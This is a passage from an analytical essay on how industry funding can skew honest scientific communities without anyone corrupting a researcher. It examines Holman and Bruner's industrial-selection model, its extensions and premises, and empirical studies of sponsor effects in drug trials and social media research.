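In the column without a boost, "funded methods" means those that would have qualified for funding. The number of scientists who qualify also varies between communities, which affects the chance of a takeover. With a boost of 20 and the standard formula, that chance is about 51 per cent if the company starts with three qualifying scientists and about 86 per cent if it starts with eight.

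A takeover by funded methods doesn't always make B look better than A, because the company considers only a scientist's rate for B. Her rate for A is drawn separately, and she may overestimate A as well. About 57 per cent of the scientists who qualify have a method that favours B over A, compared with about 12 per cent of those who don't. Given enough time, one original scientist's method will displace all the rest, and the last row shows how often that method favours B.

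The large boost therefore makes a takeover by funded methods almost certain, but gives the company only a slightly better than even chance that the surviving method will favour B in the very long run. That chance is still more than double what it would be without the boost. The company would do better still if it compared each scientist's rate for B with her rate for A, because it would no longer pay for methods that make both options look good.

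These percentages describe only the outcome after an unlimited number of rounds, not beliefs in the meantime. The calculation also ignores differences in productivity within each group. Still, it explains why a modest grant can matter so much. A boost of 20 makes a funded scientist only about a quarter more productive, but because that advantage applies at every replacement, a group that would probably have died out will probably take over instead.

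### When scientists differ less

The company's influence depends heavily on how much the scientists' methods differ. With σ at 0.02 (a variance of 0.0004), a scientist must be 1.5 standard deviations above the average to reach the same threshold of 0.48. About 7 per cent do, or on average between one and two in a community of 20. In a quarter of communities, nobody does.

Those who do qualify have success rates for B that average about 0.489, well above the true 0.45 but still below A's average of 0.500. The company usually can't find anyone whose honest results would put B ahead, so even a scientist who learned about B entirely from people the company funds would usually see the drug as worse than no treatment.

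The company can still spread the methods it funds. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* gives formulas for a single individual's chance of taking over under both orders of replacement. Under Holman and Bruner's order, one qualifying scientist among 20 has a 5 per cent chance of taking over without a boost, about 20 per cent with a boost of 20 and about 54 per cent with a boost of 100. But only about three in ten of the qualifying methods favour B over A, so the company would often pay for a takeover that left the community with the right answer. When σ is 0.05, nearly six in ten favour B.

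When σ is 0.10, about 38 per cent of scientists qualify, and their rates for B average 0.550. A boost of 100 raises the next newcomer's expected rate by 0.034, about twice as much as when σ is 0.05 and ten times as much as when it is 0.02. The shift increases with σ because more scientists qualify and their average rate for B is higher.

This complicates the case for diversity. Differences in belief protect a community in Zollman's model, and while differences in method also preserve a range of approaches, they give a company a wider choice of scientists to fund.

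### The immediate and the slow effect

Holman and Bruner point out that a grant immediately makes the recipient more influential, because she contributes more data to her colleagues' estimates. The grant also makes her more likely to train newcomers, which gradually changes the methods the community uses.

Suppose a scientist hears from two colleagues who are both testing B. One has the funded group's average success rate, 0.511, and the other has the unfunded group's, 0.427. If each runs 75 trials, the pooled success rate will be about 0.469. If funding pays for 100 more trials by the first colleague, for a total of 175, the pooled rate will be about 0.486. Nobody has altered a result, but the scientist now has more than twice as much data from the colleague whose method produces more successes for B.

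In a community with σ at 0.05, this immediate effect would rarely be enough by itself if everybody tested B and shared all their data. The average of all the data on B would then equal the trial-weighted average calculated earlier, which is 0.466 with the larger boost, still below 0.500. To raise it above 0.500 through data alone, the company would have to give each funded scientist nearly 1,300 extra trials a round. The effect can do more damage where scientists hear from only a few colleagues, or when most of those testing B happen to be funded. If the funded scientists spend their grants on A instead, the extra data are accurate on average, because the company did not select the scientists for their rates for A.

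The slow effect doesn't depend on which option funded scientists test, because the program counts all trials equally when it chooses a newcomer's teacher. A funded scientist who believes in A and tests only A still passes on a method that will make B look better than it is if her student ever tests B.

Training takes a long time, however. With a probability of 0.02 a round, somebody leaves about once every 50 rounds, so 20 replacements take about 1,000 rounds. Even then, about a third of the original scientists are still there on average, because the program picks the departing scientist at random and newcomers sometimes leave before older members do.

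A complete takeover takes much longer. When five of 20 scientists start with the funded methods and the boost is 100, those methods take an average of about 120 replacements, or about 6,000 rounds, to either displace the others or die out. Without a boost, this takes about 200 replacements, or about 10,000 rounds. If Holman and Bruner's runs were much shorter than this, there would have been time for training to change the mix of methods but not for a complete takeover.

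Scientists' beliefs may also change more slowly than the community's methods. After hundreds of rounds, a scientist has counted so many trials that new results hardly move her estimates. Newcomers start with random beliefs and learn from whatever data the community is producing when they arrive, so they will be the first to notice that B has begun to look better. They have no way of knowing that the methods changed, not the drug.

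Smaldino describes a related model, developed with Richard McElreath, in which there is no funder and research gets worse through training alone. Laboratories differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives. Effort takes time, so careful laboratories complete fewer studies. Positive results are easier to publish than negative ones, and laboratories that publish more are more likely to have their methods copied. Over many generations, effort falls to its minimum and the share of published findings that are false rises steeply, although no laboratory cheats or plans this outcome.

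This supports the idea that the slow effect can be powerful, but the two models differ in where the advantage comes from. In Smaldino's model, careless methods spread because they are quicker. A method that favours B in Holman and Bruner's model is no quicker than any other, and has an advantage only while the company pays. If the grants stopped, productivity would again be unrelated to method, so no method would be more likely to spread than another, but the scientists already trained would keep their methods and go on training others.

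Holman and Bruner don't measure the two effects separately, so the gap between their funded and unfunded curves combines both. If one reran the simulation with newcomers who copy a colleague at random, regardless of productivity, any remaining gap would be due to the extra data. To isolate the effect of training, one could let funded scientists train more newcomers but have their colleagues disregard the extra trials.

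## Which assumptions carry the result

Holman and Bruner's simulation shows that an honest community can go wrong under their rules. How far this applies to a real field depends on which rules the result needs and how closely real research follows them. Written out as an argument, the result rests on five premises:

1. Researchers' methods differ enough that some of them favour the worse option.
2. The company can tell which researchers use those methods.
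3. Money makes a researcher more productive, and productivity brings influence over colleagues and trainees.
4. Colleagues pool everybody's results without correcting for differences in method.
5. No decisive test settles the question before the damage is done.

The argument works even if the company knows little. It depends much more on how colleagues combine one another's results and on whether anyone runs a decisive test.

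### Methods that change the verdict

The argument requires researchers' methods to differ enough that some make a harmful drug look better than no treatment. If every method made the drug look a little better than it is, but none made it look better than no treatment, a company could fund whichever researchers it liked and their honest results would still count against the drug.

Reversals are fairly common in the 2017 model because the program draws a scientist's success rates for A and B separately, so her method may overstate one and understate the other. In many real studies, one researcher applies one measure to both. If she is too quick to count a patient as recovered, she will do so for treated and untreated patients alike, and most of the error cancels when she compares them. With σ at 0.05, about 24 per cent of the model's scientists have a method that favours B. If the errors on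 A and B had a correlation of 0.8, the figure would be about 6 per cent.

With the heart drugs, the error did not cancel. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and a placebo did not, so counting beats favoured the drugs however carefully the researcher ran her control group. When investigators counted deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), they found fewer among patients on the placebo. The premise is therefore most plausible where researchers disagree about what should count as success, and weaker where they agree on the outcome and differ only in how strictly they record it.

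### What the company has to know

In the 2017 model, the company knows every scientist's exact success rate from the start. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto consider this an important weakness. They argue that nobody has such knowledge in real life, including the scientist herself. If there are earlier results from which to estimate her rate, a consensus is already forming by the time the company acts. They thought it plausible that the whole result depended on the assumption of exact knowledge.

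The objection is a fair criticism of the model, but it applies less well to the historical case. Joel Morganroth's preferred measure was in print, so a company could guess that his trials would be favourable without knowing any exact rate.

A calculation from the model's rules shows that the result also holds when the company doesn't know scientists' true success rates exactly. Suppose every scientist has tested B for one round of 75 trials, and the company funds those who recorded successes in more than 48 per cent of them. Many grants then go to the wrong scientists by chance. With σ at 0.05, the funded scientists' true success rates average about 0.485, compared with 0.511 if the company knew those rates exactly. A boost of 100 trials still raises the next newcomer's expected rate for B by 0.011, about two-thirds of the 0.016 increase under perfect knowledge. With ten rounds of records,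 the increase is 0.015. The company needs longer records when methods differ less. If σ is 0.02, it needs more than 60 rounds to judge scientists as reliably as it can with ten rounds when σ is 0.05.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto tested the premise more thoroughly, with a funder that starts out knowing nothing. Their simulation has 100 scientists and a single hypothesis, A, which is true but which the industry wants the community to reject. Each funded scientist runs one study a round, and each scientist has a fixed probability that her study will support A. The program draws these probabilities from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55. The standard deviation sets how much the scientists' methods differ.

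The funder decides whom to support by Q-learning, a technique in which a program learns by trial and error which actions pay. It keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each scientist s and each action a, which is either to fund her or not. After each result it revises the entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, which depends on whether the study suited the industry. The "max" term is the best value the funder expects from its next decision, and γ, set at 0.5, discounts that value. The learning rate α, set at 1.05, determines how far the latest experience moves the old estimate. Half the time, the funder ignores the table and chooses at random. Without this exploration, the funder would commit to scientists whose first few results happened to suit the industry and miss better prospects.

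Each scientist starts with a random opinion, as if she had already seen up to 1,000 results on each side. After every round she adds all the funded results to her count, and she believes A if her estimate is above 50 per cent. A run lasts 400 rounds.

When the industry was the only funder, fewer scientists believed A as diversity rose. In many runs the industry prevented the community from ever agreeing on A, and at high diversity it could move the consensus to the false hypothesis. This contradicted what Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had expected. They conclude that industrial selection doesn't depend on prior knowledge of anyone's success rate.

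Their design supports this conclusion, with some reservations about how the funder learns. Learning rates normally lie between 0 and 1, but here α is 1.05, which gives the old estimate a weight of 1 − α, or −0.05. The funder therefore reacts mostly to recent results, and a scientist's earlier record has almost no effect except through the term for future value. The funder still succeeds, which suggests that a company that gave more weight to past results would do at least as well, though the paper doesn't test this. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto report that α and γ seem to affect only how quickly the model converges, and say that both need more exploration.

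The high exploration rate also limits the funder's influence. Suppose the funder has learned exactly which scientists report against A more than half the time, and its random choices are even. It will then fund those scientists in 75 per cent of rounds and others in 25 per cent, and most published results will still favour A unless the standard deviation exceeds about 0.115. A funder that stopped exploring once it had learned this could mislead the community at a standard deviation of 0.05, where about 16 of the 100 scientists have methods that suit it. The exploration rate may be why the industry needed high diversity to reverse the consensus.

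In another respect the funder is much more powerful than a real company. Only funded scientists produce evidence, and the funder can support as many of them as it likes. Even if it chose at random, it would fund about a quarter of the scientists each round, giving at least 10,000 results over a run, enough to outweigh the scientists' initial opinions. Since everyone counts the same results, the community will end up believing whatever most funded studies support. In the 2017 model, by contrast, unfunded scientists keep publishing, and the company can only add to the work of those it prefers.

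The later model also leaves out training. Nobody retires, methods stay fixed, and a grant doesn't help anyone pass a method on. So its results confirm that a company can find useful researchers by trial and error, and that diverse methods give it more to choose from. The model doesn't test whether a company can change a field's methods, or whether it can prevail over researchers with other funding. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did add a second funder, who chose at random, and found that the industry then needed more diversity to succeed.

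### From money to influence

The 2017 model assumes that every grant raises a scientist's output and that her influence rises in proportion. Real grants probably have a smaller effect. A company grant may replace public money that the laboratory would otherwise have won, so the laboratory's total funding rises by less than the amount of the grant. A large laboratory may also publish twice as much without attracting twice as many students.

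Weakening the connection between a scientist's output and her chance of training a newcomer reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose that, in the earlier example where five of the 20 scientists qualify for funding, this chance grows only with the square root of output, so that she must run four times as many trials to be twice as likely to train someone. By the standard formula, the funded methods then have a 49 per cent chance of taking over with a boost of 20 trials, down from 70 per cent, and an 88 per cent chance with a boost of 100, down from 99. Without any funding, the chance is 25 per cent.

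The model also assumes that newcomers copy one teacher perfectly and keep those methods for life. But a student who works in several laboratories can choose among their methods, and researchers sometimes change their minds, as Roger Winkle did when he found deadly side effects. If a few newcomers in every generation brought in methods from elsewhere, the funded methods could still become dominant, but they could never permanently displace the others.

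How much training matters depends on how much of the research the company pays for. In the 2023 model, the industry succeeds without any training because it controls all the evidence. A company that funds only part of a field needs trainees more, because its extra data alone would usually not make B look better than A.

### How colleagues combine results

The scientists in both models combine evidence in a way that a competent statistician wouldn't. They see that colleagues who test the same thing keep getting different results, but they still add up the successes and failures as if everyone had used the same method.

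She could instead treat each colleague's method as having an error of its own. In a random-effects analysis, a standard technique for combining studies, a colleague who has run n trials gets a weight proportional to

1 / (σ² + v/n),

where v is the variance of a single trial, about 0.25 here. Once a colleague has run a few thousand trials, v/n is tiny beside σ², so further trials hardly increase her weight.

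Random-effects weighting nearly eliminates the immediate effect of a grant. In the earlier example, a scientist hears from two colleagues testing B, a funded one with a success rate of 0.511 and an unfunded one with a rate of 0.427. After 50 rounds, the funded colleague has run 8,750 trials and the other 3,750. Simple pooling gives an estimate of about 0.486. With σ at 0.05, the random-effects weights differ by less than 2 per cent, and the estimate is 0.469, the same as if the company had funded neither colleague.

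This correction does not remove the slower effect. Suppose the funded colleague has trained three newcomers, who use her method and report the same success rate. If the scientist treats all five colleagues as independent, her estimate rises to about 0.494. To get back to 0.469, she would have to know who trained whom and count the teacher and her students as a single method. Averaging across methods also works only if their errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth. The model guarantees that they do, but nothing guarantees it in a real field. By the mid-1980s, many cardiologists believed that suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives, and averaging the results of trials that measured suppression could not have shown that they were wrong.

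Another possible defence is to ignore colleagues whose results look wrong. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner studied a community of honest scientists with one permanently biased member, and concluded that such a member prevents the others from ever converging on the truth. They explored two solutions, one of which lets scientists choose whom to trust. According to Weatherall and colleagues' summary of the paper, scientists who can disregard statistically unlikely data do better when each study is large, because bias is then easier to tell from bad luck. Holman and Bruner also found that scientists in this situation do best when they are highly connected, whereas Zollman's scientists did better with fewer links.

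Distrusting outliers works better against a single biased colleague than against industrial selection. A funded scientist with a success rate of 0.511 does not stand out much in a community where everybody's method is slightly inaccurate. Her report of 175 trials would typically lie about 1.6 standard errors above the true rate of 0.45, which most researchers would attribute to chance. After ten such reports the gap would be about five standard errors, so her colleagues would notice that she differs from them, but they still wouldn't know who was wrong. If the funded methods had already spread, the scientists who still measured accurately would look like outliers, and their colleagues would discount their results.

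Weatherall and colleagues warn that distrust can also divide a community, because some apparently reasonable ways of discounting unreliable sources lead to stable polarisation. The simulation by Hallgren and colleagues does not include a funder, but it suggests that scientists might share how strongly they support rival theories as well as their data. Half of its agents observed how much gas a burning substance takes up, and the other half observed how the substance's mass changes. When they exchanged only the predictions of two rival theories of combustion, one group favoured the false phlogiston theory and the other the oxygen theory. When they also told one another how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

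In practice, scientists combine studies by meta-analysis, which pools the published results on a question. In *Self-correction in science*, Bruner and Holman (2019) compared several meta-analytic techniques when journals favour some results over others. The philosopher Felipe Romero had argued that the social structure of science and its publication norms make self-correction unlikely. Bruner and Holman reply that science can correct itself if researchers are committed to the truth and keep developing new tools of inference. In *Scientific Self-Correction*, Romero and Sprenger (2020) also simulated meta-analysis and concluded that statistical reform alone will not be enough.

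Bruner and Holman's comparison doesn't settle the matter for industrial selection, because publication bias is a different problem. Corrections for publication bias try to account for studies that researchers ran but never published. In industrial selection, researchers publish every study they run, and the missing studies are those that nobody had the money to run. A meta-analyst could still compare results by method and find that suppression trials favour the drugs while survival trials don't, if there are enough survival trials.

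The case for diversity also depends on this premise. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto contrast their result with the philosopher Helen Longino's view that a community with many points of view is better at exposing individual biases. They say that commercial interests can exploit diversity, but that they don't reject the arguments for it. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Longino's claim is about communities where criticism is effective and authority is fairly equal. The scientists in these simulations never criticise a method, and in the 2017 model they gain influence in proportion to their output.

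### A decisive test

The 2017 model has no equivalent of CAST, the large survival trial that ended the dispute over the heart drugs about a decade after Bernard Lown had advised caution. Scientists in the model can only keep using their own methods, so the community never gets a result that doesn't depend on those methods.

Such a test need not be large by the model's standards. A conventional study needs about 1,600 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.50 and 0.45. The 20 scientists together run about 1,500 trials a round, each equivalent to one patient, so they could collect that much data in a little over two rounds if they all adopted one accurate measure. Training takes hundreds of rounds to change the community's methods. The modelled community has plenty of data, and it goes wrong because nobody arranges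 a common test.

The test would also have to persuade people. If a scientist had run 75 trials of B in each of 1,000 rounds and simply added 1,600 new ones to her count, the new trials would have about 2 per cent of the weight in her estimate. CAST could change cardiologists' minds because they gave more weight to deaths in a randomised trial than to any number of suppressed heartbeats. A decisive test therefore works only where colleagues already judge evidence by the method that produced it.

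The premise is most likely to hold where such a test is slow or expensive, as it was for the heart drugs. Once the Food and Drug Administration accepted suppression as a measure of efficacy, the manufacturers presumably had little reason to pay for a more demanding test.

In a different sort of model, the evidence eventually runs out. Schöppl, in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (2025), simulated 30 scientists who exchange arguments about a hypothesis and have only nine pieces of evidence to find. Three pieces tend to support the hypothesis, three tend to count against it, and three reveal nothing by themselves. The scientists are ideal reasoners who know how each piece bears on the question. In the runs with industry influence, a quarter of them follow one of two strategies. Obfuscating scientists investigate whatever they expect to be least informative. Misleading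 scientists have all the evidence from the start and share only the pieces that happen to point the wrong way.

Obfuscation increased the group's average error and its disagreements from about the tenth step, and neither had quite returned to normal after 100 steps. In a sparse network, the uninformative arguments displaced better ones because each scientist can pass on only one argument at a time. The misleading strategy roughly doubled the average error between steps 10 and 50, even though about a fifth of the runs had no misleading evidence to share.

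Schöppl did not model industrial selection. In Schöppl's model, the influenced scientists behave differently from their colleagues, and the misleading strategy is a form of selective publication. A company has no differences in method to exploit, and productive scientists gain no extra trainees. The model still bears on two of the premises. A skewed supply of evidence can mislead scientists who interpret every piece correctly, so better interpretation is not a complete defence. The evidence is also finite, so even the misleading scientists eventually help to uncover all of it, and the errors shrink. Schöppl describes this as a best case, whereas in the 2017 model a method that favours B can keep producing favourable results indefinitely.

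### What robustness can establish

No independent replication of Holman and Bruner's 2017 simulation seems to exist, although the paper has 73 citations in Scopus. The publisher's list of citing works up to 2021, *Crossref Citations*, contains no title that suggests one. The closest work is the 2023 learning model by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto. Holman and Bruner shared their code with them, but they built a different simulation rather than rerunning the original.

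Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in dense and sparse networks. This is useful because the benefits of limited communication in Zollman's model depend on who talks to whom. But they report the finding in a footnote without figures, and they describe no similar check on how newcomers learn or how colleagues pool data.

Whether this is enough depends on what the model is for. The philosopher Hannah Rubin, in *Should we use idealized models in policymaking?*, makes the counterexample argument mentioned earlier against the claim that industry money does its harm by corrupting researchers. Policies such as conflict-of-interest statements and ethics training rest on that claim. Someone who holds it won't give it up merely because a critic says that funding can also change which methods dominate a field. They will ask how, and a detailed enough answer amounts to a model.

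Rubin accepts that a counterexample may have little practical importance. If it depends on agents who behave quite unlike real people, it shows only that a universal claim is technically false, and policymakers may still be justified in acting as if the claim were true. She asks for robust results and for agents who appear to behave as real people do. She says that nobody should base policy on highly simplified models alone.

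Dunja Šešelja, a philosopher who studies such simulations, wants more than this before a model guides policy. In a commentary published with Rubin's essay, she points out that a result can survive many changes to a model and still explain nothing that happened. In Thomas Schelling's highly robust model of segregation, people's preferences about their immediate neighbours can divide a city. But the real cause in a given city may be institutional racism, which the model leaves out. Several models can also agree because they share an unrealistic assumption that nobody has varied.

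Šešelja (2022) recounts in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models* that later researchers found the results of Zollman's model hold for only a small part of the relevant range of settings, and disappear when some of the idealising assumptions change. Until modellers have tested an idealised model under different settings and assumptions, she argues, it shows that one thing could cause another, but not under what conditions. She notes that the philosophers Conor Mayo-Wilson and Kevin Zollman disagree. They hold that a model needs no such validation if its purpose is to show that something is possible, and that plausibility arguments and simplified historical cases can justify it.

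The 2017 model is good enough for that limited purpose, but as a guide to policy it has the weakness Šešelja describes. The 2023 model no longer assumes that the company knows everyone's success rate, but it still assumes that scientists add up results without regard to method. The agreement between the two models is therefore not evidence that the result would hold if scientists used better statistics.

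Šešelja recommends adjusting a model's settings and mechanisms to fit empirical data, then checking whether its results match what researchers observe. For industrial selection, researchers would need to know how much laboratories' results on the same question differ because of their methods, whether companies choose among laboratories based on those differences, and how many more students a laboratory trains when a company funds its work.

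## Evidence from real research

Most empirical work on company funding measures only how often sponsored studies favour the sponsor, compared with other studies. Industrial selection would raise that frequency, but so would corrupted judgement and selective publication, and all three can produce identical figures.

Suppose that unsponsored studies of a product favour it 50 per cent of the time and sponsored studies 62.5 per cent of the time, a ratio of 1.25. These numbers are invented, but the ratio is close to what reviewers have found for drugs. It could come about in at least three ways:

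- Under selection, some researchers use a lenient method that favours the product in 70 per cent of studies, and others use a strict one that favours it in 40 per cent. The company funds 40 researchers, 30 of whom use the lenient method. Of the 60 it doesn't fund, 20 use it. If everyone runs and publishes one study, about 25 of the 40 sponsored studies and 30 of the 60 others will be favourable.
- Under selective publication, everyone uses the same method, and 50 of the company's 100 studies are favourable. The company buries 20 of the others, so 50 of its 80 published studies are favourable.
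- Under corrupted judgement, everyone uses the same method and publishes everything, but money leads sponsored researchers to report a quarter of their unfavourable results as favourable.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what else an investigator should find. In the table, "sponsor effect" means the excess of favourable results in sponsored research.

| Where to look | Industrial selection | Corrupted judgement | Selective publication |
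|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher's work before and after her first grant | Same methods and same kind of results | Methods or interpretations move towards the sponsor | Same methods, but fewer unfavourable results appear |
| Who gains and loses funding | Favourable methods attract money and unfavourable ones lose it | No particular pattern | No particular pattern |
| Researchers without company money | They gradually adopt the funded methods | No change expected | No change expected |
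| Sponsor effect after counting all registered studies | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Sponsor effect among published studies that use the same method | Disappears | Remains | Remains |

The before-and-after comparison is the most direct, but it needs a control group, since a funded researcher may change her methods only because her whole field is changing. Researchers who have never taken company money can be hard to find. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* covers 195 drug trials published in 2013, and 58 per cent of their 397 principal investigators had financial ties to the industry.

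Researchers without industry funding may adopt a method because it is cheap or because a regulator accepts it. Both reasons applied to the trials that tested whether heart drugs suppressed arrhythmias. The evidence for industrial selection would be stronger if the method spread mainly through students trained in funded laboratories.

A registry lists trials before anyone knows their results, so it can show which trials were never published. But the test requires the results of those trials, or at least a good estimate of them.

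Comparing studies that use the same method removes the effects of both selection and biased design, so it can't distinguish between them.

### The quality puzzle

Researchers have compared industry-funded drug trials with others since the mid-1990s. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and four co-authors updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that made such comparisons. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

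Sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). They had favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). The ratio for harms was 1.37, but it is weak evidence because it came from only four papers and had a wide interval (0.64 to 2.93).

The reviewers also compared the studies on standard checks for risk of bias, such as how investigators assigned patients to treatments, whether they concealed the assignment, and how many patients they lost track of. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on nearly all of these checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or investigators from knowing who gets which treatment. The usual checks therefore don't detect whatever makes sponsored studies more favourable.

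Selection would explain this. The checks assess whether a trial answers its own question accurately, and a careful trial that counts extra heartbeats could pass them all. But other explanations also fit. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor or at a better dose than the competitor's. It can also leave an unfavourable trial unpublished, which creates no flaw in the published ones. Or it may fund drugs that work better.

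Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto infer from the quality scores that fabrication and falsification don't explain the sponsor effect. The scores are weak evidence for that, because reviewers base them on the procedures that investigators report, and someone who invents data can report excellent procedures.

Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). This suggests that some researchers claimed more than they had found, so selection of methods may not be the whole explanation. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* found something similar in analyses that compare several treatments at once. Among 25 matched pairs, all the industry-sponsored analyses reached favourable conclusions, compared with 80 per cent of the others. Effect sizes didn't differ importantly in the 18 pairs where they could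 be compared.

Money may have influenced these interpretations, or companies may have funded researchers who were already enthusiastic about the drugs. Enthusiasts can overstate their results even without payment, so telling these explanations apart also requires a record of what the researchers wrote before the grant.

### Comparing similar trials

Cochrane's figures mix trials of different drugs, comparators and outcomes. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies that compared trials within the same meta-analysis, where treatments and outcomes are similar. The data covered 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses.

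Their measure was a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio expresses how much a treatment changes the odds of an outcome. They divided the odds ratio from commercially funded trials by the one from other trials, so a result below 1 means the commercially funded trials showed a larger benefit.

The overall ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which is compatible with no difference. It was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in studies that recorded only who paid for the trial, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies that assessed whether the funder might have influenced it. In the latter group, trials at high risk of influence therefore exaggerated the benefit by about 12 per cent.

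The sponsor effect shrank when similar trials were compared, as we would expect if companies mostly gain from the choice of question, comparator or outcome. Selection could explain this, but biased design could explain it equally well. The larger effect where the funder could intervene is harder to attribute to selection, because in selection the company only funds the research. However, the two figures come from different sets of studies, which may differ in other ways.

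Cochrane's review and the later review also disagree less than they seem to, because Cochrane counted how often results were favourable, whereas the later review measured how large the effects were. Larger trials are more likely to produce a statistically significant result from the same underlying effect. If sponsored trials tend to be larger, they could be favourable more often without reporting larger benefits.

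Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses for a project called COMFIT, described in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), a modest sponsor effect even among similar trials. The funding source is unknown for 35 per cent of the 4,936 trials.

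Smaller studies rarely include enough trials without industry funding to show whether funding is associated with positive results. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found significant positive results in 85 per cent of industry-funded trials and 67 per cent of the rest. Among trials with an active comparator, the figures were 85 and 71 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But only 37 of the 157 trials had no declared industry funding, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

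### The same drugs under different sponsors

The economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials that tested the same two drugs, some funded by the maker of one of the drugs and some not. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, a rival to Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, extended this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. All were double-blind and randomised. The analysis treats each group of patients on one treatment as an observation and estimates

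efficacy = β × sponsored + (effect of this drug in this pairing) + controls + error,

where "sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker or marketer was involved in the trial and 0 otherwise. The term for the drug and its pairing absorbs how well the drug usually does against that particular opponent. The coefficient β therefore measures how much better the same drug looks, against the same opponent, when its maker is involved.

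In placebo-controlled trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its manufacturer, 47 per cent of patients responded to the drug and 31 per cent to the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer's involvement, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a gap of 2 points. The sponsor effect for paroxetine and placebo is the difference between these gaps, or 14 points.

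Across all the published trials, sponsorship raised a drug's measured efficacy by 0.17 standard deviations. The average advantage over the placebo or the least effective drug in the trial was 0.35 standard deviations, about twice the sponsor effect. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to rank as the most effective in its trial.

Oostrom then looked for the cause. Differences in dose, trial length, patients' age and other recorded features explained an estimated 4 per cent of the effect, but the confidence interval ran from −38 to 45 per cent, so trial design could still account for much of it.

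Unpublished trials seem to matter more. Oostrom had results from 77 of them and knew that many others were missing. Of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 per cent had results in the sample. How much of the sponsor effect selective publication explains depends on what one assumes about the rest:

| Assumption about unpublished trials | Fall in the sponsor effect |
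|---|---|
| The 77 with known results are the only ones | 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four trials | about 50% |
| The sample holds a quarter of all trials, and the missing ones resemble the 77 | about 90% |

The last assumption matches the registry best, but under it each of the 77 trials is counted 19 times, and Oostrom warns that the standard errors are large. Trials can also be missing for reasons unrelated to their results.

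From 2005, leading medical journals required investigators to register trials in advance, and the sponsor effect was smaller afterwards. It was also smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones. Rules on reporting results changed in the same period, so registration may not be the only cause of the decrease.

There is less evidence that investigators manipulated disappointing results to make them statistically significant. Such manipulation would make results bunch just past the usual significance threshold. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, found no such bunching overall among drug trials in the American registry. Oostrom found weak signs of it, but in sponsored and unsponsored trials alike. These findings are evidence against one common form of tampering, though other forms would not produce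 bunching.

For psychiatric drugs, selective publication probably explains much of the sponsor effect. This is not strong evidence against industrial selection, because comparing the same pairs on the same outcome excludes the choices through which selection would have most of its effect. Oostrom found that companies do make such choices, funding more effective drugs and testing a given drug against comparators that are on average 0.13 standard deviations weaker. But a company that designs its own trials can choose a weak comparator without looking for a researcher who already prefers one. Selection is more relevant where academics design their own studies and companies decide whom to support.

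### Social media research

Social media research is closer to that situation, although researchers often need the platforms' data as well as their money. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four of their sister journals.

The researchers searched public records for years in which each author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or collaborated with their employees. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand. They counted an article as tied to a company if at least one author had a connection recent enough to require disclosure under the journal's rules, which cover the previous three to five years.

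By this measure, 49 per cent of the articles had ties to industry, but readers could learn of a tie from only 20 per cent of all the articles. The difference of 29 per cent is the figure in the headline of UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). The measure probably undercounts ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which companies funded the editors.

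Only 21 per cent of authors had a tie to industry. The top tenth of authors had 79 per cent of the total years of funding or collaboration, added up across companies. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.919.

Support could be this concentrated because the company selected researchers or because it backed whoever was most productive. Including the large majority of authors, who received no support, also raises the coefficient. If a fifth of the authors shared the support equally and the rest had none, the coefficient would be about 0.8.

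Tied articles had about twice the impact of the others, judged by citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. The researchers also sorted the articles into five groups by the references they shared. Ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation, which included many experiments with false headlines. They were unusually rare in work on the dynamics of platforms, and about as common as expected by chance in work on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis.

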